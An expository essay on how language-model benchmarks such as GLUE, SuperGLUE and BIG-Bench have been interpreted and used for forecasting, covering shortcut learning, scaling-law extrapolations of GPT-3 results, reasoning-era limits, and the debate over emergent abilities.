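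In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the annotators had answered only 100 test questions, while the models answered the full test set. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour, and nobody had reported the pay for MultiRC. The researchers also found official answers that were wrong or ambiguous. A model can match such answers by learning patterns in the training data, whereas a careful person will often disagree with them.

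Another attempt to correct the ranking is less convincing. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven performance, and puts humans ahead of DeBERTa by 88.7 to 87.6. But those figures include two diagnostic sets that don't count towards the SuperGLUE score. On the eight official tasks, DeBERTa still has the higher geometric mean, by about 89.9 to 89.1.

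### Understanding or skill at the datasets

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues describe how GLUE became a general marker of progress. Its creators presented it as an evaluation of "general-purpose" language understanding, which suggested that success on its nine tasks was at least a step towards understanding as a whole. There was some evidence for this, because a single pre-trained model improved results on almost every task, including those with little training data, which would be surprising if each gain came from a trick that worked on one dataset. On RTE, accuracy rose from about 56% at GLUE's launch to 86.3% in mid-2019.

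The sceptical interpretation starts from the fact that test questions usually come from the same source as the training questions. If crowdworkers tend to use the word "not" when writing false statements, they do so in both sets, and a model can score well by learning their habits. This is called shortcut learning, and two experiments in 2019 looked for it in BERT.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task outside GLUE. The model is given a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, "People can choose not to use Google". It must then choose which assumption connects them, "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" or "All other search engines redirect to Google". In the best of 20 training runs, BERT chose correctly 77% of the time, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found this suspicious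 because the task requires knowledge about monopolies and search engines that nobody had supplied.

Niven and Kao measured how useful single words were as cues. A cue's coverage is the share of examples in which only one of the two assumptions contains the word, and its productivity is the share of those examples in which that assumption is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%, so a model that picked the assumption with "not" would do better than chance on examples where only one assumption contained it. On the test questions alone, productivity was only 52%, so a model needed other cues too, and Niven and Kao found several.

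Then they removed the claim and the reason, leaving BERT with only the two assumptions. Its best run still reached 71%. Finally, they added a reversed version of every test question. For example, changing the claim to "Google is a harmful monopoly" makes the other assumption correct. Each assumption is then right once and wrong once, so no word in it can give away the answer. On this test, BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

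The balanced test is strong evidence against taking the 77% score at face value. The earlier analysis is weaker evidence, because it compares the best of 20 runs in each condition and the runs varied a lot. BERT also had only 1,210 arguments to learn from.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested inference, which is central to GLUE. They suspected that models trained on MNLI use three rules of thumb:

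- Lexical overlap: a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a sentence implies any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a sentence implies every complete grammatical part of itself. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

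These rules work well on MNLI, whose training set contains 2,158 examples that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a new test, HANS, by generating 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The rule gives the right answer for only half of the pairs.

BERT, which scores about 84% on MNLI, was almost always right on HANS when the suspected rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy was far below the 50% that guessing would give. It scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on some other patterns, scoring 39% on certain sentences joined by "and" and 49% on clauses that begin with "if". Three older kinds of model mostly did worse. A score near zero is more revealing than one near 50%, because it means the model was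 consistently following something like the suspected rule.

### The reply to the sceptics

Both experiments tested what BERT had learned from one set of training examples rather than what it was able to learn. If a shortcut works for almost all of those examples, training does little to replace it with something better. McCoy and colleagues found that the errors became less severe when they added sentences like those in HANS to the training data. They also cite earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires telling subjects from objects. The pre-trained model apparently contained information about sentence structure that fine-tuning on MNLI did not make it use.

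Samuel Bowman, who helped create both GLUE and SuperGLUE, replied more broadly in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He argued that researchers trying to counter hype often describe language models as weaker than they are, for example by citing the failures of older models as if they applied to current ones. He thought this makes researchers less credible when they warn about harms that AI already causes, and leaves people less prepared for the effects of much more capable systems.

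Niven and Kao's conclusion shows how easily this can happen. "Has learned nothing" is close to what they measured for BERT trained on their dataset, but it goes far beyond the experiment if taken as a claim about what pre-trained language models can do with arguments. A forecaster who relied on that broader claim in 2019 would have done badly. Bowman's point doesn't vindicate the benchmark scores, though, because a model can be better than its critics believe and still draw inferences less reliably than its 84% on MNLI suggests.

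### The forecast in hindsight

The optimists were right that pre-training would carry over to a wide range of tasks, including many that GLUE never covered. They had less reason to trust the scores as a guide to which kind of model would become most capable. GPT trailed BERT by 7.7 points on GLUE, but left-to-right models like GPT led to ChatGPT and later chat systems.

GLUE could hardly have indicated this, because its tasks require only a label or a number. Training a model to predict text from left to right directly teaches it to write, but GLUE gave no credit for that ability. Such a model also learns from every word of its training text, while BERT learned to predict only 15% of the tokens in each passage. Even after ChatGPT's release, the older approach did better on the old tests. Declerck and colleagues cite a score of 58.0 for ChatGPT on SuperGLUE's cause-and-effect task, compared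 with 98.4 for DeBERTa. DeBERTa had been fine-tuned for that task and ChatGPT had received no examples, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system was more capable.

The ability to learn from examples in the input was not limited to left-to-right models. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports few-shot tests of DeBERTa on SuperGLUE. With about 1.5 billion parameters, DeBERTa came close to the average score of the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion, but scored more than 20 points below a fine-tuned DeBERTa. The success of left-to-right models therefore partly reflects developers' choice to scale them up.

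In 2026, bidirectional models are mostly specialised components. Text encoders, the direct descendants of BERT, are small and fast, so developers use them to search documents, sort messages and filter content. ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder from December 2024, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512.

Diffusion language models use bidirectional attention to write. A common type starts with a text of only blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Its training resembles BERT's, except that the share of hidden words varies from almost none to all. This variation gives an upper limit on the ordinary loss, so researchers can compare such models with left-to-right ones at least roughly. In early 2025, LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, was competitive with a left-to-right model of similar size. Google demonstrated an experimental diffusion model,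 Gemini Diffusion, that May. As far as their developers have disclosed, the leading chat models still write from left to right.

### The same faults in later benchmarks

Researchers have built hundreds of benchmarks since GLUE. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 of them from the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. About 78% of the articles defined the ability being measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 43% took at least some of their questions from existing benchmarks, which raises the risk of contamination. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and about 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

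GLUE had several of these faults. Wang and colleagues described language understanding as general, flexible and robust, which is more an aspiration than a testable definition. They based all nine datasets on existing ones, which they chose because researchers already considered them challenging and interesting. GLUE ranked models by a single average with no margin of error, and SuperGLUE did the same. On SuperGLUE's yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89% came from 100 questions, so its standard error is about 3 points. That alone adds about 0.4 points of uncertainty to the human average over eight tasks, nearly as much as DeBERTa's winning margin.

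In other respects GLUE was better designed than many later benchmarks. Its creators kept some of the answers private and added a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference questions, written to test particular features of language. One question is whether "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird". They also checked that a simple program which saw only the second sentence of each pair did no better than chance. When XLNet passed the human score on GLUE in July 2019, the best models scored 0.42 on the diagnostic set and humans 0.80, on a scale where guessing gives 0. This warning was on the same website as the record, but the diagnostic results didn't count towards the headline score.

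Benchmarks also still commonly leave out the cases in which a shortcut fails, which is the fault that HANS exposed. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will do with large numbers.

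## Extrapolating from GPT-3's loss to its benchmark scores

In 2020, OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and reported the loss and the benchmark scores of each. The versions shared a design, so forecasters could use them to estimate the scores of a larger model before anyone built it. They usually worked in two stages. A scaling law predicts the larger model's loss from its size and its amount of training text. A curve through the results of existing models then converts that loss into a score:

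size and training text → loss → benchmark score

The extrapolation goes through loss because loss falls smoothly as models grow, over many orders of magnitude, while benchmark scores can stay at chance level for a long time and then rise quickly. The second stage is to estimate how much a slightly lower loss raises the score on, say, a reading test.

### Extending the perplexity records to a human level

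A simpler kind of forecast extrapolates language-modelling results without predicting scores on other tasks. *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021), an essay in the journal of the forecasting website Metaculus, extended the downward trend in the best results on eight language-modelling benchmarks, where lower is better, until they reached an estimated human level.

The essay sets that level at the entropy of English, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in the early 1950s that it lies between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Words in the Penn Treebank dataset average 5.6 characters, so his lower estimate converts to a perplexity like this:

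0.6 bits × 5.6 characters = 3.36 bits per word

2^3.36 ≈ 10

The upper estimate gives a perplexity of about 155. GPT-3's perplexity on this dataset was 20.5, or about 0.78 bits per character, which is far better than the upper estimate and fairly close to the lower one. The essay's main results use 0.6 bits per character as the target. Its author acknowledges that a model that reached the true entropy would be superhuman, since no person predicts text perfectly.

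The author fitted straight lines to the records over time in two ways. One line used each record once, on its publication date. The other used the standing record every 14 days, which gives more weight to records that lasted. The lines reach 0.6 bits on these dates:

| Benchmark | Each record once | Every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| text8 | March 2022 | March 2025 |
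| WikiText-2 | June 2022 | October 2024 |
| enwik8 | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Hutter Prize | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank, by word | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank, by character | November 2034 | April 2035 |

The median date is June 2022 with the first method and about the end of 2024 with the second. The two Penn Treebank rows use the same newspaper text, but their dates are ten years apart. Scoring the text by letters doesn't make it harder to predict, so the gap comes more from the records and the fitted lines than from how predictable English is.

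The author acknowledged such problems and presented the dates as the output of a linear regression, not as the author's own view. The author had not estimated the entropy of each dataset, took the records from a website that relied on user submissions, and had no particular reason to expect straight lines. Some record-holding models had also trained on extra data. The author therefore concluded only that either the trends would soon break down or human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two.

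A later result gives a rough check on the earliest dates. Metaculus (2021) asked forecasters to predict the best perplexity on WikiText-103 as of mid-February 2023. The answer was 14.8, or roughly 0.7 bits per character if words average 5.6 characters. Both lines had reached 0.6 by then. The question excluded models trained on extra data, so the result isn't a strict test of the lines, but it suggests that the early dates depended on which records counted. A straight line also can't be right near the end, because it continues below the entropy and eventually below zero, so progress has to slow somewhere around the level being forecast.

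Even with a correct date, a forecaster would not have known what the model could do. The essay's example is a text that begins "The following is a proof that P = NP", a famous unproven claim in computer science. A perfect predictor would probably continue with a crank's proof, since that is what usually follows such words. Another essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, treats the link between lower loss and greater intelligence as a separate assumption. Even if enough scaling would eventually turn a language model into a general AI, a noticeably smarter model might take 10 times more compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times more, and the trend in loss is compatible with both. To choose between them, a forecaster needs benchmark scores as well as losses.

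### How Finnveden extended the GPT-3 results

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, had already put the two together. He took the few-shot results of all eight GPT-3 models in 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. The raw percentages weren't comparable, because a model that guesses gets 25% on a four-choice test and nearly nothing when it has to write the answer itself. Finnveden therefore rescaled each score between chance and the maximum:

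rescaled score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

A score of 43% on a four-choice test becomes (43 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.24. On a test with written answers, where chance is about zero, 43% stays at 0.43. Setting the maximum takes some judgement. If a tenth of the multiple-choice questions had wrong official answers, so that a perfect model could get only 90%, the same 43% would become 0.28. Where a human score was available, Finnveden assumed the maximum was about 5% higher, and for translation he guessed the maximum.

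He then averaged the scores by category. OpenAI's graph gave every benchmark equal weight, and its curve bent sharply upwards at the largest model. Much of that bend came from arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks while the average category had about 4.5. When each category had equal weight, the acceleration was much weaker. This weighting also has a disadvantage, since SuperGLUE, with its eight tasks, counts no more than a single test of word analogies.

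Finnveden plotted these scores against loss instead of model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens. That was far more text than the scaling laws of the time recommended for the small models, so they were unusually good for their size. A trend against size would have understated how much a larger model gains when its training text grows too. Plotting against loss avoids this problem, but it depends on an assumption Finnveden called crucial, that loss is a good proxy for task performance however a model achieved it. For this to hold, a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little would have to score alike if their losses were equal.

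On the resulting graph, most categories rose in fairly straight lines against the logarithm of the loss, and at similar rates. GPT-3 was in line with its smaller relatives. Three categories were different:

- Arithmetic stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose very fast.
- Scramble, in which the model restores the shuffled letters of a word, did the same.
- ANLI, a test of inference between sentences, barely left chance level even with the largest model. Its makers had paid workers to write questions in three rounds, each time to fool a model that had trained on the questions from earlier rounds.

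Finnveden thought that arithmetic and scramble were narrow tasks with a trick, so a model that starts to learn the trick soon gets most answers right. Whether such jumps are real is a separate dispute, which began in earnest with BIG-Bench, a larger set of tasks.

To extend the trends, he fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves, or sigmoids:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − x₀)))

Here s is the rescaled score, x the position on the graph (further right means lower loss), x₀ the point where the score reaches 0.5, and k the steepness. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its middle, so the data could not show whether a sigmoid or a straight line was right. The two differ towards the top, where the sigmoid flattens. A sigmoid that climbs from 0.50 to 0.73 in one step to the right reaches 0.88 after a second step and 0.95 after a third, and each step multiplies the compute by the same factor. Finnveden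 thought sigmoids were the more sensible middle guess and were more likely to prove too pessimistic than too optimistic. He left ANLI out of the sigmoids and all three outliers out of the straight lines.

The last step was to find out how large a model would have to be for a given loss. From the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020, Finnveden derived the cheapest combination of parameters N and training tokens D for a loss L:

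N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2

D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71

Because the exponents are large, even small improvements in loss require much more compute. Lowering the loss by 10% takes about 4 times the parameters and 2.8 times the text, and therefore 11 times the compute. The laws also had a known contradiction: one of them, which assumed unlimited data, implied that very large models could soon reach a given loss with less compute than one pass through the required text would take. Finnveden used a more conservative law that avoids this contradiction, though nobody had tested it at that scale.

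He concluded that near-maximum scores on these benchmarks would take at least about 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost around $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought models would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times GPT-3's compute. That would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at the same prices, but he expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce this to $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

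Finnveden expected that developers could easily adapt such a model to customer service, routine assistance and simple coding, but not that it would automate most economic activity. None of the benchmarks tested long-term planning or coming up with new scientific ideas, so he thought even a perfect score would be little direct evidence about either. He gave more weight to few-shot results than to fine-tuned ones, because a model that sees only a handful of examples has less chance to learn the kind of dataset quirks that BERT exploited.

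### Three new models on the graph

Google published PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in April 2022. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) added it without refitting the curves. The last post in Finnveden's series, in May 2023, added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. The compute figures below for GPT-3 and PaLM are 6 × parameters × training tokens. The figure for PaLM-2 is based on a press leak about its size and training text, and the figure for GPT-4 is an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI.

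| Model | Compute, GPT-3 = 1 | Above the trend | On the trend | Below the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading | Completing passages, pronouns, factual questions |
| PaLM-2 | about 23 | Much as for PaLM | Much as for PaLM | Much as for PaLM |
| GPT-4 | about 60 | ARC (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | WinoGrande (pronouns), DROP (reading with arithmetic) |

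PaLM also improved greatly on ANLI, for which Finnveden had been unwilling to draw a curve in 2020. The average score was on the trend for both PaLM and GPT-4.

The agreement is weaker than it seems because PaLM came two years after GPT-3, and the curves made no allowance for better algorithms in the meantime. Ho and colleagues estimated that compute needs halve about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress would be worth another factor of eight, as much as all of PaLM's additional compute. If that rate applied to PaLM, its average should have been above the trend, so an average on the trend means that the curves predicted too high a score for a given loss. Finnveden had the same reservation but didn't quantify it. He would also have expected fine-tuning to lift GPT-4 above the trend.

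The evidence for GPT-4 is also thin. OpenAI had published scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks on the graph, and some of those scores were close to the ceiling, where very different curves give nearly the same score. Neither Google nor OpenAI had reported the losses that Finnveden needed, so he inferred each model's horizontal position. If a score is off the curve, either the curve or the estimated position may be wrong.

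Finally, the three models cover an 8- to 60-fold increase in compute, while the 2020 forecast covered an increase of 1,000-fold or more. The curves held up fairly well on average over the first part of that range. In a comment on his 2023 post, Finnveden read his updated graph as showing that performance would reach 90% of the maximum after about one more order of magnitude of compute, and 95% after about three. Reaching 95% would then take about 100 times as much compute as reaching 90%.

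### Why laboratories' losses don't match

Finnveden could have avoided some guesswork if every laboratory had published its losses, but the figures would not have been comparable. Loss is an average per token, and laboratories split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a 100-character passage, with a total penalty of 50 nats. If one laboratory's software splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other's into 20, the first reports a loss of 2.0 and the second 2.5. Dividing by characters instead gives both models a penalty of 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, per character.

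That conversion doesn't help if the laboratories test their models on different text. Computer code, for example, is often more predictable than conversation, so the same model gets a lower loss on a test set with more code. The formulas also differ, because loss approaches zero as models and data grow without limit in the law of Kaplan and colleagues, but never falls below 1.69 in the later Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Finnveden noticed this in the comments on his PaLM post and concluded that he couldn't simply move his curves from one law to the other.

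For the 2023 update, he found an indirect route. For each GPT-3 model, he used the older law to calculate how many parameters and tokens its reported loss should have required, and then entered these numbers into the part of the Chinchilla law that can still shrink:

remaining loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For PaLM's parameter and token counts, this formula gives 0.04 for the model's limited size and 0.19 for its limited training text. By this law, Google would have gained far more from additional text than from additional parameters.

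The Chinchilla law moved up Finnveden's forecast of advanced AI, which relied on benchmark trends, because it describes how to reach the same loss with less compute. It had the opposite effect on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 draft report included an estimate based on how many parameters a model would need to match the human brain. The law recommends much more training text for a model of a given size, so when Finnveden reran that part of Cotra's calculation, the median compute requirement rose roughly 300-fold.

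### A back-test on many models

Finnveden's curves were based on a single family of eight models. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), a report by David Owen, used models of 36 sizes from 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Owen looked at two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 diverse tasks.

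To avoid the mismatch between reported losses, Owen calculated every model's loss from its size and training text, using the same scaling law. He then hid the larger models' results, fitted a sigmoid to the smaller models' results and compared its predictions with the hidden results. This back-test is more demanding than checking a curve against the points it was fitted to.

Predictions of overall scores one order of magnitude ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average. On a four-choice test like MMLU, where the usable range is 25% to 100%, that equals 0.08 on Finnveden's scale. The errors grew with predictions further ahead. From his curve, Owen estimated that models would reach a human-level score of 80% on BIG-Bench with about 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute, three times the estimate for GPT-4. He gave a 90% chance that they would reach it by 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

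Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for over half of them but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. The method still did clearly better than chance or a simple average for each task. It worked badly where only weak models had results and the score later rose steeply, because it was hard to tell from the early data when the rise would begin.

Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers, which its loss on the right answer doesn't capture. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong answer 0.25, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 0.35 but a wrong answer 0.40. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it answers incorrectly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2025)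 for the view that this kind of scoring is a main reason task scores have been so hard to predict from scale.

### Predictable averages, unpredictable tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) make the clearest case for the two-stage method in *Language Models Scale Reliably With Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They trained 104 models themselves, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text, so they had each model's measured loss on the same test text.

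Their first formula predicts loss from the training compute C and the number of training tokens per parameter, M:

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

The second term in the original scaling laws treated size and text separately. This version shows what happens when a developer deliberately gives a small model more text than is efficient in training, which companies do because small models are cheaper to run. GPT-3 had fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, about 20 is roughly optimal in these experiments, and Gadre and colleagues went up to 640. Their second formula converts the loss into the average share of wrong answers:

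error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

The researchers estimate the constants E, a, b, η, ε, k and γ from small models. With invented values of ε = 0.85, k = 2.5 and γ = 0.7, a loss of 3.0 gives an error of 54%, a loss of 2.5 gives 42% and a loss of 2.0 gives 23%. Equal reductions in loss lower the error by growing amounts, which partly makes up for each reduction taking more compute than the last.

Gadre and colleagues predicted their largest model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, from experiments that used a twentieth as much compute. They warn that errors on individual tasks can be hard to predict.

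*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined the same experiments task by task. Of the 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had results, only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to show a clear shape, or had no trend.

The two results are compatible. Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks because at least one small model (154 million parameters) beat chance on them by 10 points. This left out 29 tasks, presumably including many of the irregular ones. Averaging then cancelled out much of the remaining error. If predictions for 17 tasks are each off by 5 points in unrelated directions, the prediction for their average is off by only about 1.2.

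The choice of tasks is reasonable for a company that wants to compare two training methods cheaply, but it is a serious limitation when forecasting what AI will be able to do. The method works for abilities that small models already have to some degree. The average leaves out any ability that no small model shows, which may be the one a policymaker most wants to know about.

The 39% figure shouldn't be taken as a general rate either, because the models were small and many tasks that look trendless at that size may improve in larger models. Lourie and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. One group's models showed no trend on it because their losses were too close together, while Gadre and colleagues' wider range of models revealed one. On another test, CommonsenseQA, the scores of Gadre and colleagues' models went up and down, while the other group's rose steadily.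 One known difference is that Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices.

A more worrying problem for the method is that a comparison between models can reverse when loss is measured on different text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models appeared to do better when loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models appeared to do better when it was measured on computer code. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code, so models trained on it predict code well without being better at conversation. A curve from loss to score is therefore specific to the training collection and the text used to measure loss, and a forecaster can't safely apply it to a model with different training.

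### Other curves

Researchers have since tried to improve the second stage or do without it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compares two-stage predictions with formulas that predict scores directly from compute. The two-stage curves often fitted the existing models better but predicted the larger ones worse, possibly because the errors of the two separate fits added up. A good fit to known results was therefore weak evidence that a forecast would be accurate.

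*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens, rather than from its average loss. The paper argues that the average can't show whether a model has improved at facts or at punctuation, and that using a single logistic curve assumes scores on every task follow the same shape.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also supports Finnveden's crucial assumption. It trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some on repeated text and others on paraphrases of it. On every task, all the models' scores fell on one curve that rose steadily as loss improved, however the model had reached its loss. These results are much tidier than those of Lourie and colleagues, probably because the models had so much in common. Such a curve can still contain a steep section that the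 results of smaller models don't reveal.

### Training and computation outside the formula

All of these curves assume that pre-training determines the score. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly improved models by training them further with reinforcement learning after pre-training, often by rewarding correct answers to math and programming problems, and by letting them write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The original formula includes neither method.

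In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a pre-trained model that it had trained further using only reinforcement learning. This training raised the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The pre-training was the same in all three cases, so a forecast based on its final loss would have been the same for all three.

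This breaks the assumption that models with equal loss score alike, unless they have also had the same later training and the same amount of computation for each answer. A forecast now needs at least three inputs:

pre-training loss, reinforcement learning, computation per answer → benchmark score

Forecasters can fit a curve to any one of these while holding the other two constant, but developers change all three at once and rarely publish enough to separate their effects. A large gain between two reasoning models is therefore weak evidence that loss has fallen faster than the scaling laws predict. A forecast from pre-training alone will also tend to be too low for tasks like mathematics, where reinforcement learning can reward clearly correct answers.

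Finnveden's estimates of $1 billion and more were for training. He treated the cost of using a model as a price per word that depended on the model's size. But if a model writes thousands of words of reasoning or answers a question 64 times, a correct answer can cost many times more without the model being any larger. Two scores are then comparable only if the testers report how much computation each answer took.

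Finnveden had allowed for something like this in 2020, when he wrote that "some simple variation" of a scaled-up language model might be very capable. His curves could not show the effect of such a variation, because all eight GPT-3 models had the same kind of training.

The method is still useful in 2025 and 2026 for planning pre-training, where a developer can keep the later stages fixed and check the prediction soon afterwards. These forecasts are much shorter than Finnveden's. For example, one test in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses early checkpoints of a training run to predict scores after about 18 times as much compute.

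## Emergent abilities in BIG-bench

Finnveden's graph of GPT-3 results included two tasks, arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. BIG-Bench, with more than 200 tasks from many contributors, let researchers look for such jumps on a much larger scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of them from BIG-Bench and other tests and called them emergent abilities. If abilities arrive this way, a curve fitted to small models' scores can fail to predict them. Critics replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

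### Flat lines that later rose

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In a few-shot test, this means scores stay near chance until training compute reaches some level, then rise well above chance.

One example of an emergent ability comes from a BIG-bench task that tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. In LaMDA, a family of models from Google, scores rose only at about 10²³ training operations. The threshold therefore depends on the family of models as well as on the task.

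Another example is Word in Context, one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in the input, even the largest GPT-3 performed at chance, as did DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained with about 5 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3's developers suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause and suggested training a bidirectional model of similar size. Then PaLM, another left-to-right model, beat chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. A smaller PaLM had not, so greater scale was apparently enough.

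To find out how common such jumps were, two of the researchers sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by eye. Their lists give these totals:

| Scores as models grew | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 |
| Near chance until GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Near chance until PaLM | 42 |
| Near chance for every model | 45 |
| Other, such as erratic or falling scores | 40 |

Before PaLM, 87 of these tasks had a flat line, and PaLM beat chance on 42 of them. A forecaster who took a flat line to mean that an ability was far off would have been wrong about nearly half of these tasks within one generation of models. The 45 tasks that stayed flat in 2022 included writing Python programs, which language models now do routinely. But later models also had new kinds of training, so their success doesn't show that scale alone would have been enough.

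Flat scores as models grow aren't evidence that an ability is close, either. Wei and colleagues expect that some abilities may never emerge, such as those needed for tasks very unlike the training data. Scale also isn't the only thing that matters. On 14 of the 42 tasks, a PaLM with 62 billion parameters already beat chance, despite using slightly less compute than the largest GPT-3 and about half as much as the largest LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design differences may explain this.

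### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) accept that the scores jumped but doubt that the models changed abruptly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the expected score is p¹⁰.

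| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors in a typical answer but adds only 11 points to the score, while going from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two and adds about 80 points. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On 100 questions, the model in the first row has about a 90% chance of scoring zero, which would make it seem to lack the ability altogether.

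Schaeffer and colleagues combine this with a scaling law. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, then for an answer of n tokens:

p = exp(−loss)

share of perfect answers ≈ pⁿ = exp(−n × loss)

average number of wrong tokens ≈ n × (1 − p)

The second formula gives a curve that stays near zero and then climbs steeply, and the climb comes later for longer answers. The third gives a much steadier improvement from the same model outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent. When a model adds two numbers, for instance, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. When mistakes cluster in the same answers, more answers are perfect than the second formula predicts.

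Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold, because the mark depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose three successively larger models answer a question with two options, and give the right one a probability of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55. Their marks are 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls from 0.49 to 0.30 and then 0.20 (lower is better).

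### Tests of the mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy appeared to jump on the longer answers. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement became smooth. Four models are too few to establish the shape of a curve, so this result alone is only moderately strong evidence. A second check is more convincing because it kept the all-or-nothing scoring. With many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

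"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% came from just two scoring rules, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those rules, since a rule used for most tasks will also account for most of the jumps. Better evidence comes from rescoring LaMDA, whose Brier scores improved smoothly on tasks where its multiple-choice grades had jumped.

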